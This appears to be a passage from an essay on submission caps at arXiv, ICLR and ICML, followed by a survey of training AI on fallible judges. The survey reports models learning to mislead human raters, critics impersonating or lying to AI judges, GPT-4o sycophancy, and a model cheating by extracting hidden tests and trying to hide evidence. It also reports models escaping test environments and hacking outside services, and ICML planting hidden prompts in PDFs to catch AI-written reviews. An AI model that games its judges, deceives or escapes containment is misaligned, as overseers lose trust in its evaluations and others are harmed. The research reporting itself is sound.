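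Avasthi (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that volunteers' hours now determine how much science enters the record each month, although researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from one result to the next in days. The delay is a real problem for somebody with three good papers a month, who can submit only two and has twelve waiting after a year. But the author can often combine two narrow results into one paper, which arXiv would probably prefer. Researchers can also post work elsewhere, such as on Hexagon, a new site for AI-generated papers that people have yet to check and understand (RMF24).

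### What October's total can show

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. If submissions had simply continued to grow at their average rate over the previous year, about 3.5% a month, October's total would have been about 41,800. So there is no visible sign that the cap reduced the total.

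But the total can't show whether the cap failed, because it doesn't show how many people submitted. Suppose that September's papers came from three groups:

| Papers per person | People | Papers in September | Papers in October if everyone obeys the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 26,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |

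If the October total is still 42,000, other people must have submitted 10,000 additional papers. They may be newcomers who would have submitted with or without the cap. The cap would then have worked as intended, and the total would have been 50,000 without it. Alternatively, 4,000 co-authors who don't usually upload papers may have submitted two each for the prolific authors, and newcomers only 2,000. In that case the cap would have changed little except who uploaded the papers.

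Boboris writes that repositories are seeing sharply more submissions per author, so the cap should reduce that number. Moderators would also welcome a fall in total submissions, but it could have other causes, such as a conference moving its deadline. The number of support tickets and the time good papers spend waiting would be better measures of the moderators' workload. There was no rush to submit before the cap, because arXiv announced it on the day it took effect.

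### ICLR's two limits

ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 submissions. Only one of these may lack an author qualified to review for the conference, which roughly means someone who has published at a major conference in AI or a related field. Newcomers can therefore be on several papers only if each additional paper has a qualified co-author.

ICLR explains the newcomers' limit with data from 2026, when about 20% of submissions had no author on its list of reviewers. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of these. The rest went to review and were about half as likely to be accepted as papers with an author on the programme committee. Out of 1,000 submissions, 200 would have no reviewer among their authors, and 50 of those would be desk-rejected. If the usual acceptance rate is 30%, about 22 of the other 150 would be accepted.

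A total ban on such papers would therefore have removed a lot of weak work, but also some good papers. The chairs describe many of them as excellent. The one-paper limit is less drastic, since every newcomer can still submit one paper. About 40% of these papers (80 of the 200) had authors who submitted more than one of them. If each of those authors had two papers and kept the better one, the limit would remove 40 papers, or 4% of all submissions. It could remove more in 2027, because the chairs expect a much larger share of papers to have no qualified author.

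The 20-paper limit affects far fewer people. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. None of them had more than 20 papers accepted, and many had acceptance rates well below average. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they chose a generous number because junior researchers often can't control how many papers the head of their group joins.

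The chairs themselves raise a problem that connects the two limits. A newcomer with five papers can submit them all if a qualified researcher agrees to be named on four. This gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in. They lose nothing by being named on another paper until they reach 20, so the higher limit mainly stops the practice from becoming very large. The chairs are watching for such arrangements and have asked people to report them.

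Gift authorship would also weaken the link between submitting and reviewing. A paper with a gift author appears to add a reviewer, but if that person is already reviewing for the conference, the paper adds work without adding reviewing capacity.

At the end of its review process, ICLR reveals who wrote every submission, including the rejected ones. This should worry people who submit weak papers and have a reputation to protect, but those who have no reputation yet, or who need only one acceptance, may not care.

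### The duty to review at ICML

In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe the conference's reviewing duties. Authors must nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper they submit, and anyone who submits four or more papers must normally serve as a reviewer or in a more senior role. The chairs may reject all papers submitted by a reviewer who neglects their duties. The best quarter of reviewers get free registration.

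ICML also let reviewers make fairly broad use of AI if a paper's authors consented. Other reviewers had agreed not to use it. To check whether they did, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs telling a language model to put particular phrases in its review. A person reading the paper wouldn't normally see the instructions and would be very unlikely to use those phrases by chance. When the phrases turned up in these reviewers' reviews, the organisers rejected the reviewers' own papers, roughly 500 in all.

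This is stronger evidence than a detector's judgement of writing style, but the method catches only reviewers who give the file to an AI system and then fail to notice or remove the odd phrases. A reviewer who rewrites the output, or pastes in only part of the paper, may well escape detection. The method will probably also work less well now that reviewers know about it, so 500 is not a reliable estimate of how many reviews AI wrote.

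The penalty works best against prolific authors, who create the most reviewing work. Suppose AI saves a reviewer 15 hours, and getting a paper accepted is worth 200 hours of work to them. If they have one paper with a 25% chance of acceptance, the penalty would take away the equivalent of 50 hours' work, so honest reviewing is better for them only if the chance of detection is above 30%. If they have four such papers, they would lose the equivalent of 200 hours, and the chance of detection only has to be above 7.5%.

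ICML's experience confirms that authors who are required to review can submit machine-written reports. ICML could punish those it caught breaking an explicit agreement, but punishment doesn't make anyone read a paper carefully. If the rules allow AI, there may be no violation to punish, and the conference would have to judge the quality of the reviews instead.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe penalties for authors who abuse the system, for example by submitting AI rubbish or many small variations on one paper. The chairs can reject every paper by anyone named on the offending paper, even if that person knew nothing about the abuse. If the head of a laboratory is on 20 papers and each has a 2% chance of breaking the rules, there is a 33% chance that at least one does. This gives the head a strong reason to read the students' work or join fewer papers, but innocent co-authors can lose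 their papers too.

A milder rule seems better suited to research split into many small papers. ICML requires authors to treat their other submissions to the conference as earlier work, and to cite and discuss the related ones in each paper. Someone who has split one study into four papers then has to explain to the reviewers what each one adds.

### Journals, funders and fees

Other organisations have chosen different measures. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, and JPART have introduced submission quotas, though JPART calls its quota a pilot. *California Management Review* charges a submission fee. The US National Institutes of Health accept at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. The Center for Open Science went furthest. Cutts reports that in August 2025 it indefinitely stopped accepting new papers on its general preprint server.

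A rule like this is harder to evaluate at a journal than at a large funder, because authors can take their papers to another journal. A medical researcher who has reached the National Institutes of Health's limit of six applications will find it much harder to find a replacement funder. False names are also less of a problem for the funder, because it deals with universities, which know who their staff are.

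These rules also protect different people from different kinds of abuse:

| Rule | Whose allowance a submission uses | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, two papers a month | The person who uploads it | Co-authors take turns |
| ICLR, one paper without a qualified author | Every author | Add a qualified author's name |
| ICLR, 20 papers | Every author | Leave a name off some papers |
| National Institutes of Health, six applications a year | Every lead researcher | Name a colleague as lead |
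| A journal's fee | Nobody's, since anyone can pay again | Submit to a free journal |

In each of these cases, a fall in submissions would not be enough to show that the weak ones had gone. Reports to the curl project improved after it stopped paying for them, but reports also improved at projects that had changed nothing, so ending payment may not have been the cause.

### What would settle the question

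arXiv could learn a lot from records it already has. It could take everyone who submitted more than two papers in September and count how many papers carry their names in the following months, whoever uploaded them. If these authors' total output on arXiv fell, the cap would be limiting them. If they appeared on as many papers as before, with co-authors doing the uploading, it wouldn't.

The quality of papers that nobody submits is harder to measure, but the rejection rate for those that are submitted gives indirect evidence. If prolific authors respond to the cap by choosing their best work, as Lawford's model predicts, moderators should reject a smaller share of what they send. A randomised trial would be more convincing. arXiv could allow some prolific authors two papers a month and others four, and compare the rejection rates. If the true rates were 15% and 20%, the trial would need about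 900 papers in each group, each from a different author, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Authors' rankings of their own papers could also help. ICML collects these from people with several submissions, and its chairs use them to find papers where the reviewers strongly disagree with the author. If a conference asked for rankings before applying a quota, and reviewed a random sample of the papers the quota would exclude, it could check whether authors were holding back their worst work. For papers written mostly by AI, this would also test whether authors know them well enough to rank them.

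Even a cap that improves the average paper may exclude the wrong people. ICLR's chairs admit that their rules are harder on established researchers from other fields, and on junior researchers who are resubmitting good papers after poor reviews. arXiv's endorsement rule may also be harder on independent researchers. To measure this, the organisers would need to track how many excluded papers later appeared in good journals, and whether their authors gave up more often than other authors.

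ICLR plans to share data on its experiments, and its reviews are public, so it may produce the first useful evidence on whether these measures work. An obvious test is whether newcomers' papers do better in 2027 than in 2026, when their acceptance rate after desk rejection was about half that of papers by committee members. But the comparison could mislead if the newcomers with the best papers find a qualified researcher to add as an author. Those papers would no longer count as newcomers' papers, and the acceptance rate of the rest could fall even if every newcomer had submitted only their best work.

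## What training has shown about errors found late

Researchers have tested the first part of the fourth view, that a mistaken verdict changes the system it rewards, by training models on fallible verdicts and measuring what the models learned. Evidence on the second part, whether people can still repair the damage later, comes mainly from AI companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

### What models learn from fallible judges

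In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the first model's reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on two small language models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs for a model to learn from, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

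People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. All earned more for correct decisions.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in share of answers approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
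|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the untrained models', so they weren't careless. But the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students judging it relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

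When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem was the verdicts, not reward training in general. Judges with an hour per question might have caught more errors, but developers who need thousands of verdicts can rarely give them that long.

Google DeepMind researchers later saw the same pattern with a much more capable model and an AI judge. In the comparison runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on competition-style maths problems alone, and a weaker model judged its answers. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

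### How well people resist a fast arguer

Human judges may be easier to persuade than developers would like. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' opinions on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

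The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 6.0 points. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

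The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI's replies slower and shorter. Normally it replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average. When it was limited to about 55 words after a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the experiments this number predicted persuasion very well. Whether the claims were true made little difference. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

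This is a better argument for word limits in AI debate than saving the judge's time. But the limits only brought the AI down to the level of champion debaters, and participants still couldn't tell its false claims from its true ones. Debate judges have a somewhat easier job than these participants, who gave opinions instead of looking for a right answer and heard only one side.

The AI's persuasive effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. In training, the judge's verdict takes effect immediately, while the argument is still at its most persuasive.

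### Whether debate training makes judges more accurate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an early experiment with encouraging results. AI debaters argued about short stories, and the judge could see only the passages the debaters quoted. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, and no other oversight method in the experiment produced a significant improvement. These judges had an unusual amount to gain from the debaters because they couldn't read the stories themselves.

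Newer experiments use a proposer, which solves a problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, trained both on competition maths with a much weaker judge. The proposer gave more right answers as training went on, but in the longer form of debate the judge became much less accurate. It rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The results come from a single set of training runs, but the critic clearly had an incentive to behave this way, since it gained from every rejection, deserved or not, and always spoke last.

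The Google DeepMind researchers had more success. When they added a critic, their judge's accuracy stayed roughly stable instead of declining. At its best, the proposer trained with the critic got 74.7% of unfamiliar problems right, compared with 72.6% when it trained alone and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The gain over training alone was small but lasted, whereas the proposer that trained alone got worse after its peak. Without the true answers, developers can't tell when that peak has passed.

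This depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think such exploitation is probably the default result of debate training unless someone restricts the players. But the limits leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and the judge believed them.

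It is unclear whether the critic has to train. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitates training with less compute by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that do best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions this way reduced accuracy without a critic and raised it with one. Choosing better critiques added almost nothing. But in the Google DeepMind experiments, a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer didn't help. One possible explanation is that a proposer needs many updates to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses, which choosing among 50 solutions doesn't provide.

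Judges became more accurate in one of the three training experiments, stayed about the same in another and got worse in the third. All three used questions with known answers, so the researchers could detect a decline by checking the judges' verdicts against those answers. They couldn't do that for questions without known answers, where debate is most needed.

### Judging advice by its consequences

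Another approach is to let the judge see what an answer leads to before rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot knows what each product can do, but the customer has to ask. In one version of the training, a simulated customer rated the chatbot right after deciding what to buy. In the other, the customer first learned whether the purchase met their needs.

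A language model played the customer and simulated the outcome, so training didn't have to wait for real purchases. The simulation used the product's real features and ignored the chatbot's promises, so the chatbot gained nothing by making false ones. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them had it, while the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that none did.

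Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would not have known that one chatbot left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

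This is good evidence that a verdict informed by consequences can prevent harm that an early verdict encourages. It doesn't show that late correction works, because Liang and colleagues gave the judge the simulated outcome before the reward was set. Their method also needs outcomes that a model can predict. A model can easily simulate a customer discovering that a television lacks 8K, but to simulate what would happen to Kempe's proof, it would have had to produce something like Heawood's map.

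### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI learned the effects of one update only after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

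The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, while the error in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

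OpenAI had a chance to catch the flaw before release, because some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. It released the model anyway because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its results were likely to favour whatever behaviour the new reward had encouraged. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

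Restoring the old version worked because OpenAI still had it and could tell which update was to blame. Doing so couldn't undo any impulsive decisions people had made in the meantime. Flattery is also fairly easy to spot once millions of people are talking to the model. If the update had made GPT-4o slightly worse at tax law and more confident about it, five days would probably not have been enough to catch the problem.

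### How much depends on catching cheats

Even specialists looking for misbehaviour can find it hard to say how much it has distorted a result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it included code in its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests.

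| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | — |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model behaved the same way in each case. METR was only measuring the model, but a developer who used such tasks in training and missed the cheating would reward it as if it were honest work.

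METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI could see so much misbehaviour, and would worry more if a later model showed much less. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence, so a later model with a cleaner record might only be better at concealment. For the same reason, the flaws that developers have found within days are weak evidence of how long a typical flaw lasts, since they may be the easiest to find. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

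### The training pauses of 2026

A developer who suspects a problem can also stop training until someone investigates. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for concern, early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

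OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the two weeks to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest run, which it had held back to collect "more evidence of alignment", according to a statement quoted by Help Net Security. Some small experimental runs stayed on hold. In September the company paused training again after a model got onto the internet.

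These pauses are probably the best practical answer to the fourth view, because the model receives no further updates during a two-week investigation if training has stopped. A pause can let slow human checking catch up, but only if somebody already suspects a problem.

In July the evidence was a break-in at another company, which is much harder to overlook than a judge who has begun to favour a misleading style. The measures OpenAI describes mostly concern containing and monitoring its models, and only partly what it rewards. Two weeks is a long time for a company in a race, but it is too short for most replications.

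Developers who pause also lose time to their competitors. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it rolled back this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### An experiment that varies only the delay

None of these cases isolates the effect of correcting errors late. Wen and colleagues varied how good the verdicts were, and Liang and colleagues varied what the judge knew. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o late, but there was no version corrected early to compare it with.

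The Google DeepMind experiment would be a good starting point, because it has known answers and a judge that the model soon learns to fool. Researchers could check a random 10% of the judge's verdicts in every run. They would send the model corrections for the wrong verdicts immediately in some runs, after a delay of 10, 100 or 1,000 updates in others, and not at all in the rest.

At any point in training, a run with a long delay will have received fewer corrections than one with a short delay. Researchers should therefore compare runs both after the same number of updates and after the same number of corrections, or they might mistake the effect of fewer corrections for an effect of lateness. If accuracy varies across otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, five runs at each of five delays, or 25 in all, would give about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point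 difference between any two delays.

If the runs with a delay of 1,000 updates eventually become as accurate as those with immediate corrections, delay would only postpone the improvement, at least for mistakes that somebody finds. If the delayed runs stay close to the uncorrected ones even after receiving as many corrections as the immediate runs, the fourth view would be right about this kind of training. That could happen if each correction concerns a trick the model has already replaced with a new one. To check this, the researchers would also need people to judge the wrong answers at several points, as Wen and colleagues did.

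Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a critic, to see whether debate catches enough errors immediately that those found late matter less. In another version, they would use the late corrections to retrain the judge as well as the model. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* already does something similar in a simple picture-guessing game, where the judges keep learning as the debaters change.

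A final set of runs could restart from a saved copy of the model whenever a batch of corrections arrived, instead of continuing to train the current one. If restarting worked much better after long delays but made no difference after short ones, developers would know roughly how late they can find a mistake before it becomes worth discarding the training done since the copy was saved.
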